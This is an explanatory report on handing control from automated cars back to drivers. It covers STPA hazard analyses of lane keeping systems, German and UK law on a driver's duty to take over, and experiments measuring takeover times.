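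The car needs more room if the driver never responds, because it still has to stop. The table's figures for this case are based on the car keeping its speed for the full 10 seconds and then braking steadily at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance to brake to a stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
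| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

On these assumptions, a system that must stop before the end of the motorway has to request a takeover half a kilometre ahead at the higher speed. That is feasible if the map shows where the motorway ends, but much harder for anything the car has to detect with its sensors. The original rules required the sensors to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, which a car at 60 km/h covers in under 3 seconds. A system that only just met this requirement could not give 10 seconds' notice of a stationary object, so it had to be able to brake without the driver.

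The driver can therefore count on the full 10 seconds only when the system can anticipate the event or cope with it in the meantime. Experiments on takeover times examine whether 10 seconds is enough for the driver. Hua and colleagues conclude that no threshold is universally accepted, and that drivers may need more time in difficult traffic or when absorbed in a task.

### Four ways for a request to go wrong

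Monkhouse first sorted the requirements in the ALKS regulation by driving skill. Avoiding obstacles and passing control between driver and car had the most requirements. She then examined three control actions: setting the car's path, setting its speed, and transferring control to the driver. She identified 17 unsafe control actions, four of which concern the transfer request and correspond to the four standard types.

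In one scenario, the lane ahead is closed and an overhead sign shows a red X, which means drivers must leave the lane. The system cannot read the sign and its map predates the closure, so it continues towards the obstruction without requesting a takeover. Monkhouse requires the system to detect the end of a lane and transfer control a set distance before it, to be trained on data that include electronic signs, and to treat a map as invalid beyond a certain age.

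She found nothing in the regulation about reading such signs. In her table of responsibilities, the driver and the car therefore share the tasks of working out who has right of way and monitoring for changes, but the driver alone is responsible for safety. This is troubling because only someone watching the road would see the sign, and she assumes that the driver, who is allowed to look away, is busy with something else.

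The analysis also describes this unsafe action in two different ways. In one table, the car doesn't request a takeover when conditions such as the weather limit its sensors. In another, it doesn't request one when the driver needs to change lanes manually. The two cases need to be stated separately because a more up-to-date map would help with a closed lane but not with dirt or fog.

In one scenario, the system asks the driver to take over as it nears the limit of its operating conditions, but the driver does not respond and the car stops. Bright sunlight may have hidden the message. The driver may also have seen it without knowing they had to acknowledge it, or may have been ready to drive while the monitoring system failed to detect this. The driver missed the request only in the sunlight case, so an investigator should not treat "no response" as proof of inattention. Monkhouse requires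 warnings to be both audible and visible in all conditions and to state clearly what the driver must do next.

When fog gradually degrades the sensors, the takeover request can come late, leaving the driver little time to respond. The driver feels rushed and makes large steering or pedal movements. Darkness and heavy traffic, particularly when other vehicles are merging, also slow the driver's understanding of the scene. The system should therefore keep driving for a set time after the request, and for longer if vehicles are nearby or visibility is poor.

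Monkhouse had not previously considered that traffic density should affect the timing, though she says many of her other findings were not new. The requirement is awkward in fog, because the driver needs more time when visibility is bad, and the car has to provide it by continuing to drive with sensors that are getting worse. Slowing down helps with both problems. At 30 km/h, the car travels only 83 metres in 10 seconds.

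Monkhouse's tables describe two ways in which a takeover request or automated control can end too soon. In the first, the request stops before the driver has recognised it, and the car performs its minimal risk manoeuvre, which leaves it stopped in traffic. In the second, the system stops driving before the driver is ready, which leaves a moving car with nobody in control, much like the "Absence of Lateral Control Input" in the Volpe analysis.

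She details the second outcome under steering and speed. The system may stop steering just before a bend because its camera has wrongly classified the driver as attentive. It may also give up control while braking behind another car. The driver may then realise that the car was slowing and reach for the brake, but hit the accelerator instead or need a moment to judge how hard to press. A driver may not even know that the system has handed over control.

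Her main requirement is that the system keep controlling steering and speed until the driver has acknowledged the request and the system has confirmed for a set time that the driver is available. Requiring both is sensible, because the camera can be wrong and a driver can press a button by reflex. But a driver who is willing to take over can now fail to do so by not acknowledging the request, for example because they don't know they have to. A stricter test for completing the takeover reduces the number of cars that nobody is steering but probably increases the number that stop unnecessarily.

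Monkhouse gives reasons for a time budget that varies with the situation. Her analysis cannot show whether the regulation's 10 seconds are too short, because she leaves nearly all the times and distances as "x".

### Why an unanswered request is hazardous

A minimal risk manoeuvre is less risky than driving on without a competent driver, but a car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind. The Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems that Hua and colleagues describe stop in the lane they are in and cannot pull over to the hard shoulder. The Mercedes-Benz system also calls the emergency services. Honda's system moves to the shoulder if there is one and otherwise to the outermost lane.

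The danger of an unanswered takeover request depends on why the system made it. In a slow queue, the drivers behind are close but need to slow down only a little to stop. A system built for traffic jams, such as Honda's, also requests a takeover when the jam clears and the traffic behind is speeding up. If the driver does not respond, the car stops while faster traffic is making a stationary vehicle more dangerous to other road users.

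Faster systems must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which partly addresses the danger of stopping in a traffic lane. However, the car still needs a gap in the traffic and somewhere safe to stop. A car that stops in the outside lane of a motorway with no hard shoulder remains a hazard.

An unanswered takeover request is clearer when written as a missing driver action, such as "the driver does not take over after a request when the car is about to stop in a live lane". The hidden message or the confusing instruction then belongs in the loss scenario. Monkhouse instead lists the unanswered request under "provided". Turning that into a requirement would produce "the system must not send a request that the driver will not act on", but no system can know in advance whether the driver will act, and withholding the request would usually be worse.

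### Where the driver belongs in the diagram

That statement does not mention the driver, which is connected to how Monkhouse models control. In France's extension to STPA, the human is at the top of the control structure and commands the automation, which commands the vehicle. In *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, Monkhouse and Ward (2024) accept this arrangement for supervisory control, such as in an industrial plant, but argue that it does not suit cars. Besides supervising, drivers use the same controls as the automation, sometimes at the same time.

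Some lane keeping assistance pushes on the steering wheel while the driver holds it. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, a computer can mix the driver's steering with its own. In both cases, the driver supervises the automation while also steering alongside it. A diagram that shows only a chain of command can leave out how the two steering inputs combine.

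Monkhouse's lane-centring analysis identified two ways the driver and the automation can interact unsafely. In one, the driver starts to steer around an object, feels the wheel push the other way and gives up. In the other, the driver and the automation steer in the same direction and together exceed the tyres' grip. She was surprised that NHTSA's lane-centring analysis had not considered vehicle instability as a hazard, given that the system controls the steering.

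Her alternative model has three levels: strategy, such as choosing a route; manoeuvring, such as avoiding an obstacle; and control, such as turning the wheel. The person and the machine can both act at every level. For each driving skill, the analyst records who performs it, who monitors it and who is responsible for safety. When looking for causes, the analyst asks the usual questions and two more: whether the person or the machine misjudged an event or lost track of the situation, and whether either chose the wrong action or took too long to choose.

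The case for this model is strongest for systems in which both parties steer. It fits ALKS less well because the driver neither steers nor supervises for most of a journey, and the driver and the system share control only in the seconds around a takeover. The risk is concentrated in those seconds, though, so a model that handles them well is still useful. A conventional control structure could also represent some of the overlap by adding an arrow from the driver directly to the steering.

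Placing the driver at the top of the diagram makes it plain who has the final say and prompts the analyst to examine each of the driver's commands, including the decision to switch the automation on. Monkhouse and Ward's argument still allows an analyst to examine these commands with the driver elsewhere in the diagram, but the ALKS analysis shows how easily they are overlooked. The system is the controller in all 17 unsafe control actions. The driver appears only in their contexts and causes, and an unwise handover to the automation is not among them. The table adds the driver's side of four situations.

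| Situation | The system's unsafe action, from Monkhouse | The driver's unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| The lane is closed and no request comes | Not provided: sends no request | Not provided: does not take over as the car nears the closure |
| The driver does not act on a request | Provided: sends a request that leads to a stop in the lane | Not provided: does not take over before the car stops in a live lane |
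| The request comes late in fog | Wrong timing: sends the request too late | Provided: steers too sharply on taking over |
| The system stops steering before a bend | Wrong duration: stops too soon | Not provided: does not steer when the system is off |

The type differs between the columns in three of the four rows, so the results of comparing incidents by type will depend on whose action the analyst records, even if everyone agrees about what happened.

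### When the driver has to ask

A driver may also need to take over without a request from the car. In the on-road study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, in which a hidden human driver imitated an ALKS, participants had to take over to leave the motorway because the system followed only the main road. A driver who remembers the exit late has less time to find a gap in traffic, even if the automation is working correctly.

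Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) include this kind of failure among the unsafe control actions in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*. Their framework applies STPA to psychological harm, such as fear or a loss of trust, and does not cover physical injury. In their example, a Level 4 car turns into a narrow street at dawn. A pedestrian pulled along by a dog steps out from between parked cars, and the car makes an abrupt emergency stop when it could have slowed down and steered around them.

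One of the driver's control actions is "decide and request control". The driver may fail to request control, for example after the car has left its operational design domain, or may request it too late, when the car is in the middle of a critical manoeuvre. According to the paper, a late request may come from a mistake, a poor decision or a false belief about the state of the vehicle.

The framework also covers how the car responds to a driver's request for control. The system may ignore the request because it never received it or gave it too low a priority. Or the system may deal with the danger first because it has calculated that the driver would not have time to. That refusal could prevent a crash and still terrify the driver. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, describes a similar case in which a brake fault makes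 the car swerve from side to side during a lane change. The system does not respond when the driver asks to take over, which increases the driver's stress.

On a scale modelled on the ASIL levels, Sirgabsou and colleagues rate the driver's late request C and the ignored request B. These ratings do not apply to lane keeping. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself, so its occupant may take over but does not have to. An occupant who does not ask for control after the car leaves its design domain has therefore breached no duty. The tables also link neither of the driver's two failures to a specific hazard. In a Level 3 car, the same omission could leave the car without a driver. The entries are most useful as a reminder to include the driver's request as a control action, which Monkhouse's ALKS analysis does not do.

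### How far the lists agree

*Hazard analysis of an Automated Lane Keeping System using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Elizebeth, Khastgir and Jennings, 2025) identifies 87 potential unsafe control actions, compared with Monkhouse's 17 for the same kind of system. The count depends on how many control actions the analysts include and how finely they divide the contexts, so the larger number does not by itself make the analysis more thorough. Monkhouse, for instance, left low-level control of the steering and brakes out of her worked example.

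According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues' summary, the causes identified in the 2025 analysis include software faults, limited sensors, and errors in the interaction between person and machine, such as drivers relying on the system too much. The causes in Monkhouse's analysis fall into the same broad groups, which is some reassurance that neither analysis missed a whole kind of cause. The two could still differ on most of the individual failures.

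The closest comparison is Monkhouse's, between her own lane-centring analysis and NHTSA's. Both identified the transfer of control as a source of hazards. NHTSA focused on the system switching off too early or too late and on whether the driver was attentive. Monkhouse identified drivers who could not override the automation or misunderstood what it was doing, and combined steering inputs that made the car unstable. She found the two analyses hard to compare because NHTSA's included components and sensor failures, while hers stayed at the level of the whole vehicle. She acknowledges that she would have found more causes if she had fully examined the driver's request to take control back.

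Analysts can disagree about the roles of the human and the machine before they begin listing failures. In November 2021, Monkhouse ran a roughly four-hour workshop with eight engineers from Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software. She asked them to consider an automated vehicle at a refinery and say, for each driving skill, whether the human or the machine performed it, which monitored it and which was responsible for safety. Their answers differed widely. She could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers had understood the exercise differently, and some of them were working from memory. The participants thought discovering the differences was valuable in itself.

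Leveson and Thomas's claim that the four types cover every unsafe control action holds only for the actions the analyst has put in the diagram. If "driver requests control" is missing, the analyst will miss a late request by the driver, however carefully they apply the four types. A manufacturer would do better to have separate teams draw the control structure and compare their diagrams before anyone starts listing unsafe actions.

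## The legal duty to take over without undue delay

In a hazard analysis, a takeover is late if it comes after the car needed it, even if no driver could have been faster. Traffic law must also decide whether the driver is to blame for the delay. Germany has had a rule on this since 21 June 2017, when sections 1a and 1b of its Road Traffic Act took effect, according to a 2018 Bundestag research paper.

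### When a German driver must take over

The current Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), allows a driver to use an automated driving function only as intended. The intended use depends largely on the manufacturer's description of the system, which may, for example, limit it to motorways. The car must be able to recognise when the driver has to steer, and must signal this perceptibly, for example by light, sound or touch, "with sufficient time reserve" before it gives up control. Whoever switches the function on is still legally the driver while the car steers.

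Section 1b allows this driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must stay "ready to perceive" so that they can take over at any time. They must resume control without undue delay (*unverzüglich*) in two situations:

- The system asks them to.
- They recognise, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the automation as intended no longer hold.

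In *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) interprets these rules as covering only Level 3. The old wording made that hard to see because it referred to "highly or fully automated" functions. Bavaria's highest state court, the BayObLG, explained in its *Beschluss v. 21.10.2024* (2024) that lawmakers had based these terms on a scale from a transport ministry round table. The federal government (Bundesregierung) equated "fully automated" with Level 4 in its evaluation of the rules, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021).

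Parliament passed the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundestag, 2026) on 26 March 2026. According to the Bundestag papers, one aim was to make the Road Traffic Act's terms for automated driving functions more consistent, and the Act now simply calls them "automated". The driver's duty is the same as in the earlier wording on the juris site.

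A Level 2 driver cannot rely on section 1b. The German federal government notes that turning away from the road in a car with only driver assistance can count as negligence.

### Why there is no number of seconds

Section 121 of the German Civil Code defines *unverzüglich* in a rule unrelated to driving. Someone who wants to cancel a declaration they made by mistake must do so "ohne schuldhaftes Zögern" after learning of the mistake. Transblawg's *unverzüglich/without undue delay* quotes the official English version, "without culpable delay (without undue delay)". The translation in the University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* has "promptly" in the brackets instead. "Promptly" alone would lose the element of fault, since a person can be slow without being to blame.

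A court therefore has to establish when the duty to act began and whether the driver was at fault for any of the delay that followed. The government confirmed in its 2021 evaluation that this depends on the individual case.

The bill required the car to make a "timely" request and the driver to take over "without undue delay". The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, found both terms too vague. Its objections and the government's replies appear in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017). The Bundesrat wanted the minimum time to reflect human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds, plus a safety margin. It also wanted the car to warn the driver in advance and give up control only once the driver had taken over. The consumer federation vzbv likewise complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten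 Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill did not define a timely request.

The German federal government agreed to change the wording of the car's duty to request a takeover from "timely" to "with sufficient time reserve", and left the minimum values to international rules. UN Regulation No. 157 later set these values for lane keeping systems. The government refused to set a time limit for the driver, replying that *unverzüglich* ("without undue delay") was an established legal term and that a driver who receives a request must not delay.

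The refusal was sensible. Someone already watching the road could plausibly take over in two seconds, but a two-second limit would have put many drivers in breach even if they looked up from a book as soon as the request came. A ten-second limit would have encouraged drivers to keep reading while the car approached an obstacle. Requests also differ in urgency, as the Bundesrat itself noted in its comments on data storage. A car may request a takeover because it cannot read a dirty speed sign or because a crash is imminent.

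The drawback of the "without undue delay" standard is that drivers cannot know in advance exactly how quickly they have to act. The legal test and the hazard analysis can also give different results. If the car requests a takeover three seconds before reaching an obstacle and the driver takes the wheel after two and a half seconds, the takeover is too late to be safe, but the driver has not delayed culpably. If the driver spends eight seconds finishing an email before taking over, while the car continues to drive safely, the delay is culpable although it creates no hazard.

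### Late takeovers and missed triggers

Section 1b keeps apart the neglected responsibility and the missing control action, which accident summaries tend to merge as "inattention".

| Duty in section 1b | Example of a breach | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Stay ready to perceive | The driver sleeps while the car drives | Neglected responsibility; no unsafe control action unless a fallback trigger occurs |
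| Take over on request | The driver finishes an email before taking the wheel | Wrong timing, or not provided if the driver never takes over |
| Take over in obvious circumstances | The driver keeps watching a film while every warning light is flashing | Not provided, with not watching as the cause |

The duty to answer a request applies mainly to late takeovers. The duty to act on obvious circumstances covers drivers who miss a trigger that the car does not announce. The Act allows these drivers to look away, so their breach is failing to act on something they should have noticed even with their attention elsewhere.

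### What is obvious to someone who may look away

Before the bill became law, the Bundesrat noted that what is obvious depends on how much attention the driver has to pay, which the bill did not specify. If drivers had to watch all the time, even a missed road sign would be obvious. If they had to watch some of the time, it would take something like sudden snowfall. If they could turn away completely, only an event such as every warning light flashing would count. The Bundesrat asked for examples in the statute and for a list of permitted activities that would make clear whether drivers could use their phones.

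The Bundesregierung agreed in part and said it would consider a new paragraph on what drivers must do. The Act as passed gives drivers the right to turn away and the duty to stay ready to perceive, but it contains no examples. A driver who may turn away cannot also have a duty to notice every sign, which rules out the strictest of the three readings. The duty also rules out complete withdrawal, since a driver wearing a sleep mask would not be ready to perceive anything. Drivers must therefore notice flashing warning lights, and probably also snow heavy enough to darken the cabin or change the sound of the tyres. It is less clear whether they must notice a light snowfall that is visible only through the windscreen.

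A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News expected the courts to settle what counts as obvious and how that fits with drivers' freedom to look away, and warned of uncertainty for early adopters. The courts may have few cases to decide soon. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their Level 3 systems, and no manufacturer had introduced such systems in significant numbers.

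The Bundesrat also found a gap in the driver's duty, which depends on whether the conditions for intended use have ended. A car can get into danger while those conditions still hold. The Bundesrat suggested adding a duty to take over when the driver recognises, or must recognise, that taking over is necessary to avert a present danger, but Section 1b does not contain one.

For the car that follows old white lane markings towards a row of cones, the driver's duty to take over depends on the manufacturer's description of intended use. If the description excludes roadworks, the conditions for intended use have ended, and a driver who sees the cones must take over. If it does not, section 1b read literally imposes no duty until the car issues a takeover request. A court might still find a driver negligent for seeing the danger and doing nothing, but it would need a basis beyond the wording of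 section 1b.

The manufacturer's description therefore affects how much of the risk the driver carries. The Bundesrat considered it "very questionable" to let manufacturers define intended use when liability depended on it. The government replied that systems differ, and that manufacturers would not describe theirs more narrowly than the law allows because this would reduce sales. That is a weak safeguard, because a company can advertise motorway driving prominently and put the exclusions for roadworks, spray and low sun in the manual.

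Japan has a comparable rule. Under its Road Traffic Act, a driver may use a phone while the automation drives only if they can immediately recognise that the conditions for using it no longer hold and can reliably operate the car. The Bundesregierung reports that the Japanese amendments took effect from April 2020 and also require cars to store operating data. The Japanese rule is more explicit that the driver must be able to notice the change, but it is just as unclear how someone absorbed in a phone would do so.

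### The UK's user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves the driver of monitoring. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The person in the driving seat is then the "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged.

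The Act calls a takeover request a transition demand. The demand starts a transition period, and the user-in-charge must take control before that period ends. The Act leaves the length of the period to the requirements attached to each vehicle's authorisation, which must give a person enough time to prepare and take over. The vehicle must drive safely during the period and deal safely with a user who does not respond.

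Until then, the user-in-charge has immunity from offences arising from how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can take action against the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The immunity does not cover some of a motorist's duties, such as insuring the vehicle. It ends when the transition period expires, even if the user has not taken control. A person who takes control earlier stops being a user-in-charge and is responsible for their own driving from that moment.

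This scheme has no equivalent of Germany's "obvious circumstances" rule. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose 2022 joint report led to the Act, argued that nobody should rely on a user-in-charge to respond to anything except a transition demand. If snow covers the road and the car sends no demand, the car has failed and the company is responsible.

The British rule is easier to obey and apply, and it gives manufacturers a strong reason to detect the end of the operational design domain. The German rule keeps a human backup for cases the car misses, but the value of that backup depends on whether people who are looking at something else can notice unannounced triggers, which a legal duty alone does not ensure.

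Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people for an accident that a car causes while driving itself, but it owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate. In Germany, a driver who switches the automation on in snow when the system description rules this out is outside the intended use from the start, and so has no right to turn their attention away from driving.

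Most of the British scheme still depends on secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the full Act and asked for evidence on the safety principles that vehicles will have to meet. That summer it consulted on permits for automated passenger services, which can run without a user-in-charge and which it wanted to begin piloting in spring 2026. It held a further call for evidence on the detailed regulatory framework from December 2025 to March 2026. On the government's timetable, drivers of private cars will not get the immunity until 2027.

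### A driver who responds after 12 seconds

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway and signals the driver to take over, with a transition period of 10 seconds. The driver takes the wheel after 12 seconds. A second later the car hits a broken-down lorry. A driver who had taken over within five seconds would have avoided it. For the British column below, suppose also that the 2024 Act is fully in force and the car is authorised under it.

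| Why it took 12 seconds | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|
| The driver put down a book, looked at the road and mirrors, and struggled to understand the scene | Possibly no undue delay, if a conscientious driver would have needed as long | Immunity ended at 10 seconds; a prosecutor must still prove an offence |
| The driver finished an email | Undue delay, beginning well before 10 seconds | Immune for the first 10 seconds, open to prosecution after that |
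| The driver was asleep | Breach of the duty to stay ready, even before the request | Immunity ended at 10 seconds; sleep does not extend it |

In Germany, the 10-second requirement applies to the car and does not entitle the driver to use the full 10 seconds. A driver who was writing an email and took over after eight seconds could still be in breach. In the UK, the driver's immunity stops when the transition period ends, whatever the driver was doing. The reason for the delay matters only after that, for example when a court compares the driving with that of a careful and competent driver.

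If the transition period were 15 seconds, under British law the driver would have responded in time and would be responsible only for the last second, when they were in control. Under German law, the result for the driver who was writing an email would hardly change, because longer notice from the car does not excuse the driver's delay.

Compensation follows different rules from blame. In Germany the vehicle's keeper is liable without fault, so someone injured in the lorry can claim compensation regardless of what the driver was doing. The driver's liability depends on fault. In the UK, the insurer's special liability under the 2018 Act covers accidents that the car causes while driving itself. Because the driver took the wheel one second before the impact, the parties could argue over whether the car or the driver caused this accident.

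They would also need evidence of the 12 seconds. The Bundesrat wanted German cars to record the reason for each takeover request and the time until the driver took over. The Bundesregierung rejected recording additional data on privacy grounds. Under section 63a of the Act as passed, the car stores the time and position whenever it requests a takeover and whenever control passes between the driver and the system. An investigator can work out the delay from these two entries, but not whether the driver was occupied with an email or a book, and the German case depends on that difference.

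## Experiments on taking over, with and without a request

Courts need to know how long a conscientious driver would have taken when they judge a 12-second takeover, and engineers need the times of the slowest drivers to set a time budget. Researchers have measured takeovers many times, mostly in driving simulators and after a takeover request. In some experiments, the driver gets no request and has to notice the hazard unaided.

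### The stages of a requested takeover

A driver who is playing a game on a tablet when the takeover request comes has to look up, put hands and feet back on the controls, and switch off or override the automation. The driver then needs more time to steady the steering and understand what the surrounding traffic is doing. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) separates the preparation before the first steering or braking input from the driving that follows.

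Her thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden covers four experiments in real cars, three on a test track and one on public roads. A driver in the middle of the back seat secretly operated a second steering wheel and pedals, so the car seemed to drive itself. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz setup. The times below run from the takeover request.

| Stage | Average | Slowest driver |
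|---|---|---|
| First glance at the instrument panel | 0.7 s | 6 to 7 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.2 to 2.2 s | 8.7 s |
| Automation switched off | 2.9 to 4.1 s | 11.6 s |

Drivers did not all carry out the steps of taking over in the same order. In the public-road experiment, 30 people received four requests each during an hour's drive. After 72% of the requests, they first looked at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. In about 5% of cases, they switched the automation off before looking at the road ahead. Within 10 seconds, everyone had put a foot on the accelerator, but they had put a foot on the brake after only 7% of the requests.

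Most researchers measure takeover time up to the moment when the automation is off or the driver first steers or brakes. By that measure, a driver who turns off the automation with a button while still looking at the dashboard has completed the takeover, even though the driver is not yet watching the road.

Drivers take longer to return their attention to the road than to switch the automation off. Pipkorn found that, until 15 seconds after the request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than when they drove the same road manually. At 110 km/h a car covers about 460 metres in 15 seconds, compared with roughly 90 to 125 metres in the average time drivers took to switch the automation off. The car's design may explain some of the delay, because the request drew drivers' eyes to the instrument panel. Drivers also have a good reason to look away from the road ahead when they check the mirrors.

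Steering and speed seem to settle sooner. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites a public-road study in which all drivers stabilised their driving within 5 seconds.

A driver's first input can be fast but poor. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, point out that a driver can achieve a short takeover time by braking hard, which forces the vehicles behind to react. They put 57 drivers in a simulator and, seven seconds before the car would reach a crash scene on a motorway, asked them to take over. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and different memory tasks.

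Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, which the researchers define as how capable the driver felt minus how demanding the task seemed. Because speed and quality depend on partly different things, a car that measures only how quickly the driver takes the wheel will miss some bad takeovers.

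### An average of 2.72 seconds

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeover time. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. According to a summary by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the request added sound or vibration to a visual signal. Age made no consistent difference.

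The meta-analysis is still useful for such comparisons, but 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for a time budget because an average of averages largely hides slow drivers. The studies also predate the sale of Level 3 cars, and many put people in urgent situations that a good Level 3 system should avoid.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on control transitions, selected from 277 database records. They measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Other researchers stop timing when the driver's hands are on the wheel or when the driver presses a button, so two studies can report different times for the same behaviour.

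The table gives some of the results listed in the review, from experiments by Körber, Li and Yoon and their colleagues. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how much individual times vary around the mean.

| Experiment | Situation | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Körber | Young drivers, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) |
| Körber | Young drivers, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s (1.17) |
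| Körber | Young drivers on the phone, heavy traffic | 3.66 s (1.24) |
| Li | Young drivers reading, no urgency | 3.61 s (1.79) |
| Li | Older drivers reading, no urgency | 4.33 s (1.84) |
| Yoon | Watching a video, visual request | 2.42 s (1.09) |
| Yoon | Watching a video, visual request with vibration | 1.88 s (0.80) |

Heavy traffic added almost a second to takeover time, and very little more when the driver was also having a phone conversation. The spread within each row is larger than most of the differences between rows. Takeover times are also skewed, with many drivers near the average and a few who take far longer.

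For this reason the review recommends a time budget that adapts to the driver and the situation. The car would predict the takeover time and add a buffer. The review predicts that outcomes will improve as the budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse if it becomes too long, partly because a driver may treat a very early request as a false alarm. It describes this relationship only qualitatively and gives no figure for how long is too long. The proposal fits Monkhouse's argument for more time in poor visibility, but it requires the car to predict how a particular driver will react at a particular moment, and the buffer has to make up for any error in that prediction.

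### Workload and readiness

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested whether a busy mind slows a driver down, using 38 drivers in a simulator. A recorded voice asked them to take control because of either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a crashed car in the left lane. Before the request, they were doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. Each driver went through all six combinations of hazard and activity.

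After their first input, drivers took about 15 seconds to pass the pedestrian or stop, and 8.6 seconds to pass the crashed car or stop. Conversation and the memory task made no detectable difference. These times start roughly when an ordinary takeover time ends, so they are not comparable with the 2.72 seconds.

I would not read this as proof that workload is harmless.

The drivers rated the trials with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task, which suggests that the task did not load them in the way the researchers intended. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too seldom to reveal a small delay.

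The researchers also looked for bodily signs of readiness. The drivers' baseline skin conductance did not change with the task, and they had fewer separate skin responses when talking or memorising than when they had nothing to do. A car relying on such a sensor would have trouble telling a ready driver from an unready one.

### An obstacle and no request

A Level 2 driver has to take over without any request. In the first Swedish test-track experiment, 76 people followed another car for 30 minutes while supervising an assistance system that worked almost perfectly. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle, either a stuffed garbage bag or an inflatable car. The system neither braked nor steered around it, and 28% of the drivers hit it.

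Pipkorn found that all the drivers were paying close visual attention to the road during the event, so looking away does not explain the crashes. All but one looked surprised, which suggests that they had noticed the obstacle. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and others did so too late or steered too late. In STPA terms, the first group did not provide the takeover and the second provided it with the wrong timing.

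In interviews after the drive, the people who crashed said they had expected the car to avoid the obstacle. Those who avoided it had been unsure, or had not expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed. Video recordings show people watching the obstacle approach, which fits what the drivers who crashed said, although they could also have said it to excuse the crash. France's extension to STPA would record their expectation as a false belief about how the automation behaves.

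High trust did not always lead to a crash. Pipkorn suggests that the trusting drivers who steered in time were still predicting how the scene ahead would develop, while the others had stopped doing so. The experiment did not measure this directly.

Some participants had to keep their hands on the wheel. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), an earlier thesis that gives the crash rate as one third, reports that drivers crashed as often with this rule as without it and began to steer at similar times. Holding the wheel saves the time needed to reach for it, but these drivers were waiting for the car to act.

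A stricter rule might do more. Llaneras and colleagues had better results when drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road had to take hold of the wheel and switch the system back on. In their test the car drifted out of its lane, which a driver may feel through the steering wheel. Investigators of crashes on public roads have also found that drivers had their hands off the wheel for long periods, but the Swedish result is a reason not to assume that keeping their hands on it would have prevented those crashes.

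At Level 3, a missing takeover request is a failure of the system. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, simulated such a failure with 72 volunteers and analysed the results of 50. The car followed another vehicle at about 60 km/h and, after a few minutes, began to follow too closely. In half of the runs, a written warning to brake appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, an undated summary of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the probability of a collision was 6% with warnings and up to 52% without.

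The training may have widened that gap, because the participants had practised responding to the written warning and so had a reason to wait for it. But a Level 3 driver on a real road has the same reason, so the comparison is more relevant to Level 3 than to Level 2.

The volunteers rated their trust in the system at 4.66 out of 7 on average after runs with a warning and 3.90 after runs without one. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the experiment to 28% afterwards. These ratings measure how a failure affects trust, but not whether the more trusting volunteers reacted later, which is the question the Swedish experiment addressed.

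### The same obstacle after an early request

The Swedish researchers repeated the obstacle test with a system that was fully responsible for driving and issued a request when the driver needed to take over. The participants could do other things for 30 minutes. The request came either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, which was 15 or 6 seconds before the car in front began to move aside. Nobody crashed. Drivers who got the earlier request generally braked sooner, sometimes before the obstacle was in view.

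A third group in the experiment had only adaptive cruise control, which kept their distance from the car in front while they steered. They received no request and none of them crashed either, so the lack of a request does not by itself explain the crashes in the first experiment. Having to steer, like receiving a request, makes it clear who has to act. The drivers in the first experiment had also spent half an hour in a car that steered and braked so well that some of them expected it to deal with the obstacle.

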